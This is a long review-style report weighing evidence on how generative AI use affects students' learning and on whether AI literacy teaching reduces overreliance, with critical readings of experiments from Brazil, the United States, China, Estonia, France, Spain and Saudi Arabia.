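The Brazilian trial with a surprise test after 45 days suggests that the loss can last. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui randomly assigned 120 business students to study with ChatGPT or with traditional methods. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5 per cent on the test, against 68.5 per cent for the traditional group (*d* = 0.68). But the reported statistics imply that only 85 students took the test, and with almost three in ten missing, the groups may no longer have been alike. If weaker students in the traditional group were more likely to stay away, for example, the difference would look larger than it was. Students in the ChatGPT group could also use it freely, so the result doesn't separate those who asked it to explain a topic from those who had it do their work.

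*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a benefit from equally free use of AI. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. One group could use any generative AI system, and about two-thirds of them used the ChatGPT account provided. On a test without AI straight afterwards, this group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later, it was still 5.1 points ahead on a new test. Each lead equals 0.27 standard deviations.

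Cheating may explain part of the AI group's lead on the first test. Students in that group were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for at most about a third of the lead. Cheating is less likely to explain the lead a week later, when students answered new questions.

The more important limit is that the session gave students little to do except study. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, and students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. A student at home can spend the time she saves on something else. Contractor and Reyes make this point and don't predict that wider use of AI will raise learning.

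Other experiments also had mixed results. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) found no overall effect on learning in two laboratory experiments, with exploratory evidence that the effect depends on how students use the AI. Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and found an average benefit of 0.18 standard deviations. Learning losses often occurred where AI could do the practice for the learner, as in Turkey, but the experiments differ in so many other ways that this pattern is only suggestive.

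### Explaining or drafting?

Contractor and Reyes also used a language model to read the conversations and sort the students by what they had asked ChatGPT to do. About half of those who used ChatGPT worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain concepts, and about a third had it do the work, mostly by drafting the essay. The table shows how many standard deviations each group was ahead of the students without AI.

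| Outcome | Explanatory use | Drafting use |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day, without AI | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Test a week later, without AI | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Quality of the essay written with AI available | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Quality of an essay written a week later, without AI | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Students who used ChatGPT for drafting wrote much better essays at first, but a week later they wrote no better than students who had never had AI. Those who asked for explanations seemed to keep more of their advantage. One would expect this difference between offloading answers and getting help with understanding.

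However, the comparison is exploratory. The researchers randomly assigned who could use ChatGPT but not how students used it, and students who ask for explanations may be more interested in the topic or better at studying. The groups were also small, at roughly 35 and 25 students. A week later, neither result for explanatory use was statistically significant.

The test scores barely support the contrast. Students who asked for explanations kept about two-thirds of their initial lead and students who had ChatGPT draft essays kept nearly three-fifths, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the contrast comes from the essays, and ChatGPT had written part of the first ones. A detector classified 54 per cent of the text from students who used ChatGPT for drafting as AI-generated. Much of their initial advantage therefore didn't come from learning, and they could hardly have kept it.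 A proper test would randomly assign some students to a chatbot that only explains and others to one that also drafts.

### Homework in a Chinese county

Experiments in which researchers give students an AI system can't show what students do with AI over months of ordinary homework. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) studied this in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, using the records of 26,811 students at nine secondary schools in one Chinese county. In June 2025 the students reported when they had first used generative AI. About 80 per cent had started by then, at different times over nearly three years.

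The researchers used these different starting dates to estimate the effect of AI, using a method called staggered difference-in-differences. For a student who started using AI in January 2024, they would compare her exam scores in December 2023 with her scores six months later, then subtract the change over the same months among students who never started. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the two groups and of anything that affected everyone, such as a harder exam. The method works only if both groups' scores would have changed in the same way without AI. Before students started using AI, the two groups' scores were almost identical and moved together, which supports this assumption but can't prove it.

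Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18 per cent and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 per cent. Both percentages are relative to the average score among students who were not yet using AI.

Losses on the high school and college entrance exams were 24 and 18 per cent, but only among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier. The average loss among all AI users was about 7 per cent on each exam. Riley wrongly presents the larger figures as falls in overall student performance.

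Even the loss on monthly exams equals 1.4 standard deviations, which the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls extraordinary by the standards of education research. The figure is this high partly because the researchers averaged scores across seven to nine subjects, and averages vary less from student to student than marks in one subject. In maths alone, the loss was 22 per cent, or 0.84 standard deviations. Strömberg and colleagues point out that their percentages resemble the 17 per cent loss in Turkey. But Contractor and Reyes put the Turkish loss at only 0.19 standard deviations, so the Chinese loss in maths is more than four times as large relative to the usual differences between students.

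### Did the students outsource their homework?

Strömberg and colleagues inferred how students used AI from homework times, because they could not see what students typed. Students without AI almost always needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81 per cent finished faster than that and had high homework scores but low exam scores, a pattern the researchers call homework outsourcing. Half of these longer-term users took less than 45 minutes, which the researchers call full outsourcing. *The 50 Percent Problem* reports this as half of all students, but the figure covers only the longer-term users.

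Students who used AI but still spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who took equally long. These AI users had done no better than average before they started using AI, so they were not simply the strongest students. This suggests AI did little harm when students kept putting in the time. But researchers did not assign them to spend that long, so they may have differed in other ways, such as having stricter parents or knowing better how to study with AI.

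Homework alone probably can't explain a 20 per cent loss. Students saved two to three hours a week, or 5 to 6 per cent of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework teaches more per hour than most other study, and that the same students probably outsourced other schoolwork too.

Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5 per cent on monthly exams, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30 per cent. This pattern is consistent with AI use causing the losses, but students who had fallen behind for other reasons may also have turned to AI more. Students in the top third before AI lost 24 per cent, and those in the bottom third lost 16 per cent. But high achievers in the second physics trial by Dai and colleagues did better in the exam when they could request AI feedback. Ready answers may harm strong students even though hints help them,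 but the two studies differ too much to establish this.

### What else could explain the losses?

The main threat to the Chinese study is that something else may have happened to students at about the time they started using AI. The World Bank gives the example of a child whose parents leave to work in another region. She may study less and also turn to AI, and the method would then attribute the whole drop in her scores to AI. Strömberg and colleagues reply that such large drops are extremely rare without AI. Only five students who were not using it lost more than 20 per cent over six months. This is a good argument against family troubles as the main cause, though they could still explain part of the loss.

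The reported starting dates are harder to explain. Some students reported first using generative AI in September or October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. The estimated loss for the earliest users was already about 25 per cent in early 2023, compared with 16 per cent in June 2025 for students who had been using much better systems for five months. It is unclear what tool could have done so much of a Chinese student's homework that winter. If these students had misremembered and actually started later, their losses should also have appeared later.

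Few students started that early, so this puzzle has little effect on the average result for monthly exams. It matters more for the entrance exams, because the losses of 24 and 18 per cent depend on students who said they had started by June 2023, before the popular Chinese chatbot Doubao existed. The monthly exams are therefore better evidence of harm, though even their figure of 20 per cent may be too high.

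### Problems that students can paste into a chatbot

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of maths problem on ALEKS, an online learning platform, because they did not know which students used AI. Students could paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems were much harder to hand over because students had to read a plot and move things around on the screen. Chatbot use should therefore have sped students up mainly on word problems, whereas becoming faster at maths or less patient with it should have sped them up on both kinds.

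The researchers found the second pattern in 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9 per cent relative to their time on graph problems. The drop was 31.3 per cent in high school and 9 per cent in middle school. Fifth-graders, who probably had less freedom to use AI, showed no detectable change. On a college placement test, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised. These results are good evidence that many students were giving word problems to AI.

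The evidence that students learned less is weaker. Rismanchian and colleagues used 6,698 answers from supervised placement tests, all to questions that the software assigned regardless of how well a student was doing. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to the odds for graph problems. If students had previously solved 60 per cent of the word problems, they would now solve about 53 per cent. The uncertainty interval runs from a 44 per cent fall to a 2 per cent fall, so the true loss could be very small.

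In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent instead. Rismanchian and colleagues, four of whom work for the company that owns ALEKS, argue that only AI explains both changes. But the two changes could have different causes. Students who use a chatbot during an unsupervised test will get more word problems right, whatever they have learned. The fall in supervised tests could come from something else that affects word problems more than graphs, such as weaker reading. The study-time records and the test results also come from different groups of students, so the researchers can't show that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later did badly.

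This method will also become less useful because AI systems can now read graphs and operate a web browser, so students can give them both kinds of problem.

### What follows for feedback?

None of these studies measured what happens when students get AI comments on work they have already done. The losses most likely came from skipped practice, and a student who writes a full draft before asking for comments has done much of that practice. A loss of 17 or 20 per cent is therefore a poor guide to the effect of AI feedback.

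In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the control group also saw complete solutions, but only after trying a problem and getting it wrong. They later did better than the people who could ask for an answer before trying. Every group received this feedback after mistakes, so the experiments didn't test its effect. But the result fits the cover-letter experiments, where seeing a finished rewrite helped people who then had to write alone.

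Feedback can still reduce practice, for example when a student in a writing course accepts a rewritten paragraph instead of revising her own. GPT Tutor's hints more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores unchanged, so the work students do with a feedback tool's help can also be a poor measure of how much they learn from it.

Students may also ask for answers from a chatbot that their school provides for feedback. The researchers in Turkey had instructed GPT Base to act as a maths tutor, but most students asked it for the answers.

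## What is AI literacy, and do students who have more of it rely on AI less?

A school can restrict the chatbot it provides, but students have others at home. Lessons in AI literacy might help them with any chatbot. AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being able to use and judge them. Studies conflict on whether people with more AI literacy rely on AI less, partly because researchers measure it in very different ways. None of these studies can show whether teaching it would help.

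### What students are supposed to learn

Long and Magerko's influential 2020 list of AI literacy competences has 17 items. Researchers still use it, though it predates ChatGPT by two years. For *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) had Claude and ChatGPT write test questions based on the list.

The newest reference on AI literacy for schools is the OECD and European Commission's framework, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026). It has 19 competences in four groups: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. The final version came out on 18 June 2026, after more than 2,000 people commented on a draft released in May 2025. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* lists the lack of a shared definition of AI literacy as one reason a framework was needed.

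Several of these competences apply directly to AI feedback. Students should know how to get useful feedback from an AI system and be able to justify accepting, revising or rejecting what it produces. The OECD and European Union suggest an exercise in which advanced students compare an early draft with a version revised with AI feedback. The students mark which changes came from the AI and which from their own thinking, then explain which suggestions they used, adapted or ignored. Other competences, such as comparing how much energy AI systems consume, have no obvious bearing on overreliance.

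The table divides AI literacy into five parts and gives the most plausible way in which each could reduce the two kinds of overreliance.

| Part of AI literacy | Accepting wrong feedback | Relying too much on correct feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing how models generate text and fail | She looks up references because she knows that AI invents some | Little effect, since the comment is right |
| Prompting | She supplies the assignment and rubric, so fewer comments miss the point | She asks for a hint instead of a rewrite |
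| Judging output | She checks each suggestion against her draft and what she knows | She may learn something by thinking about the change |
| Deciding when not to use AI | She avoids AI for tasks it does badly | She practises the skill herself first |
| Ethics | Little effect | She may hesitate to hand in the AI's wording as her own |

Some of these could also backfire. A student who is good at prompting can get a finished paragraph faster, and learning about AI's mistakes may make her more cautious without improving her judgement. Judging output also takes knowledge of the subject, which a lesson about AI can't supply. One of the framework's classroom examples is mostly a history lesson, in which students check AI accounts of a historical event against primary and secondary sources.

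Deciding when not to use AI is the part of AI literacy most relevant to a student who relies too much on correct feedback. At the advanced level of this competence, students weigh a task's complexity and its need for human judgement against the ethics of using AI. They aren't asked to consider whether they need the practice, although that is often the main question for a student.

### Feedback literacy is a different skill

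Students who know a lot about AI may still lack feedback literacy, the ability to make sense of comments and use them to improve. *Fostering feedback literacy by scaffolding self-regulated feedback* takes its definition from Carless and Boud, who described four features in 2018. Feedback-literate students value feedback and see their active part in it, judge the quality of their own and others' work, manage their feelings about criticism, and act on comments.

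This overlaps with AI literacy when students have to judge a comment, but a student may have one without the other. A student who knows that chatbots make things up may still not know how to respond to "develop your reasoning". Another who is used to careful teachers may work hard to include a theory that a chatbot invented.

*Fostering feedback literacy by scaffolding self-regulated feedback* (2026) also reports an experiment with 118 first-year students in two English classes at a Chinese university. Both classes revised their writing three times over a semester, one with feedback from ChatGPT and the other with feedback from classmates. After adjusting for students' starting scores, the ChatGPT class ended 0.17 points ahead on a six-point scale of feedback literacy. The gap was barely statistically significant, and with only one class in each condition, almost any other difference between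 the classes could explain it.

The scale also favoured the ChatGPT class. Students rated how often they did things such as carefully considering comments before deciding whether to use them. The researchers left out the questions about giving feedback because the ChatGPT class gave none, but reviewing classmates' work was a large part of what the other class had practised. The same paper notes that students often learn more from giving feedback than from getting it, because they have to find the errors themselves.

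### Rating oneself or passing a test

Researchers often measure AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) used a 31-item questionnaire on technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI. Tully and colleagues object that such ratings measure whether people believe they have the skills, so they wrote a 25-question multiple-choice test on topics such as where AI is used, how it works and how to use it well.

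The two methods can rank the same people differently. Someone who has read one article about neural networks may rate her technical understanding higher than a computer science student who knows how much she has left to learn. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani et al., 2026), a French classroom study, found that students' self-reports predicted neither how they handled a chatbot nor how well they did on the task.

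Students may also judge their skill by work that AI helped them produce. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), university students who described how their AI skills had developed reported better assignment grades more often than better exam grades. They also reported that it was harder to get better at evaluating AI output, the part of AI literacy most useful against wrong feedback, than at other academic uses of AI.

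A knowledge test avoids the problem of students overrating themselves, but it doesn't measure what they do. A student may correctly answer that chatbots invent references and still paste an invented one into her essay. To find out how students behave, researchers have to watch them work with an AI system that makes mistakes.

The OECD plans something closer to this for PISA, its international survey of what 15-year-olds know and can do. Students will work in simulated online environments that include social media and generative AI tools (Media and Learning, *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*), and the survey will cover more than 90 countries and economies (Teacher magazine, *PISA 2029*). But the plan for the test is still a first draft (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026, *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) Assessment Framework*), and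 comparable results are years away.

### Trust in AI and willingness to use it

*Trusting AI Too Much?*, a South Korean survey of 300 university students who had used AI for their studies, provides the most direct evidence that AI-literate students rely on AI less. Students with higher AI literacy reported less overtrust, meaning too much trust in what AI tells them. Surprisingly, students who were more confident in their academic ability, or more interested in learning for its own sake, reported more overtrust, though one would expect them to check AI's answers more.

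All the measures came from one questionnaire, and nobody observed the students using AI. If they rated their own literacy, as is usual in such surveys, the link may partly reflect how they like to see themselves. A student who thinks of herself as a critical user will probably say both that she understands AI and that she doesn't trust it blindly. In the small study of programming students in Florida, where researchers recorded what students did with flawed advice, self-rated AI literacy was not significantly linked to whether they followed it.

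In one of Tully and colleagues' studies, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test of AI knowledge, on which the median score was 18. They then saw a page of ChatGPT's writing and rated how they would use such a tool for four assignments, including an opinion piece and a poem, on a scale from 1 (not using it) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Students with ten more correct answers gave ratings about half a point lower on average. The correlation is roughly −0.23, so knowledge accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in willingness to use AI. Two in five students failed an attention check, but excluding them didn't change the conclusion.

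Tully and colleagues found that people who know less about AI want to use it more, and they explain this by a sense of magic. People who don't know how a chatbot writes a love poem are more impressed that it can, and this makes them want to use it, even though they also think AI is less capable and fear it more than knowledgeable people do. In four polls the researchers ran, between 64 and 74 per cent of respondents predicted the opposite, that people who know more about AI would want to use it more.

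The pattern depends on the task. In another study by Tully and colleagues, with 1,006 people, those who knew more about AI were less keen to have it do tasks that seem to need human qualities such as emotion, but keener to have it do other tasks. A student who knows more about AI than her classmates might therefore be more willing to let it fix her commas and less willing to let it judge her argument. Tully and colleagues didn't test feedback, though, and the upper end of their scale describes answer offloading. Willingness to use AI also isn't overreliance in either sense, since a student may use it often and check everything.

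### Learning more from AI

Skill in using AI may matter more than knowledge about it. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to teach themselves how language models work by studying for at least three hours a day for three days. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group averaged 56 per cent on the exam afterwards, and the other group averaged 48 per cent.

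Students gained more from ChatGPT if they were good at writing precise prompts, checking the answers and refining their requests. Their grades and prior knowledge of the subject did not significantly affect how much they gained. Beginners with these skills did especially well with ChatGPT, while those without them gained much less.

It is unclear how Anand and Idan measured the skill. In one passage they include it among the things students rated before the experiment, but in another they say they inferred it from behaviour and never asked students to rate it. The result could therefore mean that skilled students learn more from AI, or that confident ones do. The comparison between the two groups is also less reliable because 20 students without ChatGPT dropped out before the exam, compared with 9 of those who had it.

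Students who learn more from AI may not rely on it less. The more skilled students were somewhat more likely to name AI as a way they preferred to study (a correlation of 0.26). This doesn't necessarily contradict Tully and colleagues, because a student can be good at getting explanations out of ChatGPT without knowing much about how it works, or vice versa.

### Knowing more and judging oneself worse

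Fernandes and colleagues found an apparently harmful effect of AI literacy. They gave 246 American adults 20 logic problems from the law school entrance test and required them to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem. On average, participants solved 13 but thought they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT alone solved slightly more than they did. The overestimate matters for reliance because someone who believes that she and the AI got nearly everything right has little reason to check the answers.

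People who rated their technical understanding of AI higher overestimated their scores more. The correlation was 0.21, which explains about 4 per cent of the differences in overestimation. The other two parts of the questionnaire, critical appraisal and practical use, were not significantly linked to overestimation. Fernandes and colleagues call these correlations small and advise caution, and they report a similar pattern in a second study with 452 people. However, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

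The correlation has at least two other possible explanations. People who overrate themselves in general would overrate both their knowledge of AI and their test score, which alone would produce the correlation. Participants also filled in the literacy questionnaire after the problems, so those who thought they had done very well with ChatGPT may have concluded that they understood AI well. A knowledge test taken before the problems would largely rule out both explanations. Until someone runs that study, the result applies mainly to people who think they understand AI, whether or not they do.

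### Why correlations can't show that teaching works

Students with more AI literacy differ from other students in many ways, any of which could affect how they use AI. For example, suppose careful students accept 30 per cent of flawed AI suggestions and hurried students accept 60 per cent, whatever they know about AI. If careful students are also more likely to have read about AI, students who have read about it will accept fewer flawed suggestions on average, even though the reading had no effect.

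| | Careful students | Hurried students | Flawed suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High AI literacy | 80 | 20 | 36% |
| Low AI literacy | 20 | 80 | 54% |

A survey of these students would show a gap of 18 percentage points in favour of AI literacy. But teaching the hurried students everything the careful ones know would not narrow it, because they would still be in a hurry.

Motivation could affect both AI literacy and reliance on AI. Contractor and Reyes argue that students who place less value on learning are more likely to delegate work to AI. In their experiment, students who rated their AI skills higher were more likely to describe AI as adding to their own work and less likely to describe it as a replacement. Skill may lead to that view, but students who care about learning may also put more effort into using AI well. Ability could also affect both, since a student who is better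 at spotting errors may also find it easier to learn about AI.

In a survey, students' experience with chatbots could hide a real benefit of teaching AI literacy. Students who use chatbots every day probably learn more about them, but may also get into the habit of accepting their answers. That habit could cancel out the advantage of knowing more, so AI literacy would seem useless even if a good lesson helped. The correlations that Fernandes and colleagues found are therefore not evidence against teaching students about AI.

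In a study of 401 adults, Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI reported using it more, even after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge, desire for autonomy and readiness to adopt technology. But researchers can adjust only for differences they measure, and carefulness is hard to measure with a questionnaire.

The trial by Anand and Idan has the same weakness, although Walker and colleagues include it among their 52 strong causal studies. Anand and Idan randomly assigned access to ChatGPT but not skill, so their trial can show the effect of access, but only a correlation between skill and larger gains.

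Anand and Idan write that 60 to 90 minutes of training can raise the performance of the weakest users, but no group in their experiment had such training. They gave some of the beginners who had ChatGPT a map showing which topics to study and in what order. These students averaged 45 per cent on the exam, compared with 38 per cent for beginners who had ChatGPT without the map. Those with the least skill in using AI seemed to benefit most. Neither the difference in scores nor the larger benefit for less skilled users was statistically significant.

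## Has AI literacy instruction reduced overreliance when tested?

AI literacy lessons have changed some of how students use chatbots, but none of the tests described here shows convincingly that the lessons stop students from accepting wrong output. In the most direct test, a randomised experiment in Estonia, reading about ChatGPT's mistakes did not significantly reduce how often students accepted its wrong answers, and it led them to reject more of its correct ones. A practical workshop in France had more encouraging results. Researchers who taught students for longer mostly asked them how they used AI instead of observing them use it. None of them established whether lessons help students who rely too much on correct feedback.

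### Reading about ChatGPT's mistakes

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a simple form of instruction, a text that students read on a screen. The 36 participants were in their last year of high school in Estonia, which was planning to bring AI into its schools. The researchers randomly assigned 17 of them to a control group, which read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The other 19 read the same introduction plus sections on how ChatGPT predicts text, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. On average, these students read for 3.4 minutes longer than the control group.

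All the students then worked through eight maths puzzles from a competition for seventh- and eighth-graders. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was correct for four puzzles and wrong for four. Students could accept ChatGPT's answer or choose one of four others. In one wrong solution, ChatGPT calculated that an object on a scale weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted its answer.

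Overall, students accepted 52.1 per cent of the wrong answers. The table compares the two groups. Its last two rows are calculated from the group averages. *d'* measures how well people tell sound suggestions from flawed ones.

| | Introduction only | Introduction and AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 81% | 63% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 56% | 49% |
| Right decisions, of 8 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
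| *d'* | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Students who read the AI literacy text accepted correct answers less often by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant difference, and wrong answers less often by 7 points, which was not significant. They seem to have become more cautious, with no sign that they got better at spotting mistakes. The lower *d'* could easily be chance in a study this small, so the text may not have harmed their judgement.

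Puppart and Aru doubt that a general distrust of ChatGPT explains their results, because distrustful students should have accepted fewer wrong answers too. But the students who read the text did accept slightly fewer, and by a rough calculation from the published figures, the true effect could be anything from 27 percentage points fewer wrong answers accepted to 13 points more. The study could therefore have missed a large effect, so it also gives little support to their suggestion that even a larger trial would probably not find one.

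The way the researchers excluded students may also have exaggerated how much caution the text caused. They left out five students who read the AI literacy text in less than 30 seconds, but applied no such check to the control group. Students who took longer over their decisions accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected more correct ones. If students who rushed the reading also rushed the puzzles, removing them from one group would leave that group more inclined to reject answers, whether right or wrong. The control group had also read only about ChatGPT's strengths, which may have made those students more willing to accept its answers.

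Students rejected a wrong answer 69 times, but found the correct answer themselves in only 22 of those cases. Students who sense that a solution is wrong still have to solve the puzzle, which a text about ChatGPT can't teach them to do.

The text may also have told students something they already knew. Students who read it reported learning more than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but not significantly more about its limitations. Most 18-year-olds in October 2024 had probably heard that chatbots make mistakes, but they still needed to know which of the eight solutions contained one.

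Two earlier experiments that Puppart and Aru cite had better results with short texts. Chiang and Yin reduced people's overreliance by warning them that an AI system performs worse on data unlike the data it learned from. After reading Morrill and Noetel's five-minute AI literacy text, people less often accepted wrong advice or ignored correct advice. That would be a real improvement in judgement, from a text about as long as the one in Estonia. However, both experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a chatbot they use every week. Chiang and Yin also told people when to expect mistakes, which is easier to act on than a general list of things that can go wrong.

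### Practising with a chatbot

Clerc and colleagues gave French students aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on questioning a chatbot. The students first learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be incomplete or wrong, and discussed common problems in AI answers as a class. Then, in small groups, they received a goal and a prompt meant to achieve it. They predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it on a chatbot, judged the answer, and rewrote the prompt or asked another question if the answer fell short.

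Two days later, each student had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot, on different topics from those in the workshop. Every problem came with a suggested prompt, which students could use or replace with their own. Three of the six prompts were underspecified, meaning they left out information the chatbot needed. For example, one might be a question about why a balloon shrank, with no mention that it had been in a freezer. Students judged whether the chatbot's answer was correct, could ask follow-up questions, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

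The main results compare 76 students who attended the workshop with 40 who did the same problems without it.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a well-specified prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted an underspecified prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an underspecified prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Better judgement seems a more plausible explanation for these results than for those in Estonia, because the workshop students rejected many more of the poor prompts than the control group did but only a few more of the good ones. The evidence that they had become more selective is weak, though. Their *d'* for prompts was 0.53, against 0.28 in the control group, but this difference was not significant. The workshop's effect on the acceptance of poor prompts was also not significantly larger than its effect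 on the acceptance of good ones (interaction *p* = 0.228).

Accepting a poor prompt also isn't quite overreliance, because the student hasn't seen any AI output yet. The students' judgements of the chatbot's answers measure overreliance more closely. Workshop students distinguished more clearly between answers to good and poor prompts, and the difference was significant (*p* = 0.012). This is the study's best evidence that a lesson can improve how students judge AI output. But the comparison covers only the problems on which students had accepted the suggested prompt, and the workshop students had already rejected more of the poor ones.

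The largest difference was in follow-up questions, which workshop students asked about twice as often. The researchers did not collect the conversations, to protect students' privacy, so they don't know what the students asked. Some might have asked questions that would help them understand the topic, such as why a balloon shrinks in the cold, while others might have just asked for a better answer to copy from.

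The workshop students also seem to have written better prompts of their own. When students in the control group replaced a well-specified prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4 points lower out of 20 than when they accepted one. Workshop students' scores showed no such drop. So some students in the control group had the confidence to reject a suggestion but not the skill to improve on it. Any lesson that mainly encourages students to be sceptical risks the same result.

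All these differences could partly reflect existing differences between the classes. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable rather than randomly assigning students, and they had no measure of the students' prior ability in science. They also left out 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test, and another 19 who didn't finish all six problems. At least a quarter of the workshop students are therefore missing from the results. If the students who missed the test or didn't finish were less motivated, the remaining workshop students would look better than a typical class.

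The higher scores don't show that students learned more science, because everyone could use the chatbot throughout the test. Clerc and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the 1.1-point difference as modest. The test also came only two days after the workshop, so it is unclear whether students would still question a chatbot this way a month later.

### Students who say they check more

A five-hour course at a Spanish university taught students to check ChatGPT's answers, but the researchers measured checking only by asking students whether they did it. Bravo-Duarte, Villajos and Soriano (2026), in *FOURCHAT*, compared 111 students who took the course with 39 who didn't, drawing lots to decide which teaching groups took it. The students were studying psychology, labour relations or tourism. The course took place on seven days over three months. It included a class on prompts, ethics and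 ChatGPT's mistakes, a recorded talk by an AI expert, and an activity in which students asked ChatGPT for scientific references and checked whether they existed. The control group searched for academic information on a topic of its choice.

Before and after the course, students rated how much they trusted information from ChatGPT and how often they checked it, each with a single question on a 1-to-5 scale. Trust fell from 3.36 to 3.01 among students who took the course and from 3.28 to 3.04 in the control group, and the difference between these changes was not significant. Trust may have fallen in both groups because students became less impressed with ChatGPT over a term of using it.

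Checking rose slightly, from 3.01 to 3.16, among students who took the course and fell from 3.36 to 3.02 in the control group, leaving the two groups only 0.14 points apart. Bravo-Duarte and colleagues conclude that the course was effective, but about 70 per cent of the gap between these changes comes from the drop in the control group. They suggest that the questionnaires made those students wary of using ChatGPT at all. The control group was small, so it may also have started high by chance and then drifted back towards the average.

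The statistical evidence is also weak. The result is significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test would give a *p* value of about 0.095. The published statistics imply about 350 answers to each question, but 150 students answering twice would have given 300. After three months of lessons on the importance of checking, some students probably gave the answer they thought their teachers wanted.

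A much longer course in Saudi Arabia appears to have had very large benefits. In *From tool to scaffold*, Alshehri, Lamouchi and colleagues (2026) compared two classes of undergraduates learning academic writing in English. For 11 weeks, one class of 31 students learned to write prompts, compare AI outlines with their own drafts, check claims and citations in scholarly databases, and decide when to acknowledge AI's help. For each major assignment, they also kept a log of their prompts, the AI output they had looked at, which suggestions they accepted or rejected, and why. The other class, of 22 students, followed the same syllabus without this training.

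Both classes first averaged 11.2 out of 20 on a timed essay. By the end, the class with AI training averaged 15.2 and the other 11.9, a difference of about two standard deviations. On a 100-point questionnaire about digital critical thinking, the trained class rose from 57 to 90 while the other stayed at 56.

Alshehri and colleagues warn that their effects are suspiciously large. They point out that the trained class did more structured work, may have been excited by new tools, and had spent weeks practising exactly what the questionnaire asked about. The results are also oddly regular. In the control class, the questionnaire total rose by an average of 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Because these totals are whole numbers, 21 of the 22 students must have scored the same both times, and the other must have gained one point. People who answer 20 questions twice, ten weeks apart,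 are hardly ever so consistent. In the trained class, almost everyone's essay mark must have improved by between three and five points. Unless there is a good explanation for these patterns, the results deserve little weight.

Even without these doubts, the study couldn't show whether the logs reduced overreliance. As Tao and colleagues point out, the logs were only one part of a larger programme, and the researchers did not measure how students responded to individual AI suggestions. In their written reflections, all 31 students described finding and correcting problems in AI output. One had removed a fake citation and looked for a real study instead. But students could report only the mistakes they noticed. The researchers would have had to check the essays to find out how many fake citations remained.

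Hou, Zhu and colleagues used better evidence, since they collected chat histories and group reports as well as questionnaires. Their 226 participants solved problems in groups using generative AI, and some also received teaching, structured discussions and AI-supported mentoring meant to encourage critical thinking. These students used AI more thoughtfully, adopted less AI-generated content and produced more creative solutions. Their ratings of their own critical thinking did not improve significantly, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the change.

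Adopting less AI content could again reflect more caution without better judgement, since the rejected content may have been good. These students' solutions were more creative, which suggests that caution at least didn't make their work worse. However, the support continued while they worked, so the results don't show how they would have behaved after a lesson that ended before they opened the chatbot.

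### After the lessons end

A small pilot at an American university suggests that students can do well in AI literacy lessons and then return to their old habits. *Developing Higher Education Students' Artificial Intelligence (AI) Literacy for Academic Writing* (Kolahdouzipour and Kulavuz-Onal, 2026) describes four 75-minute lessons in a first-year seminar with 18 students. The lessons covered the students' own voice in writing, how language models work, how to write prompts, and which uses of AI are ethical. Students rewrote AI-generated paragraphs in their own style and debated whether imaginary students had used AI fairly. Kolahdouzipour, who taught the lessons, found the students engaged and thoughtful.

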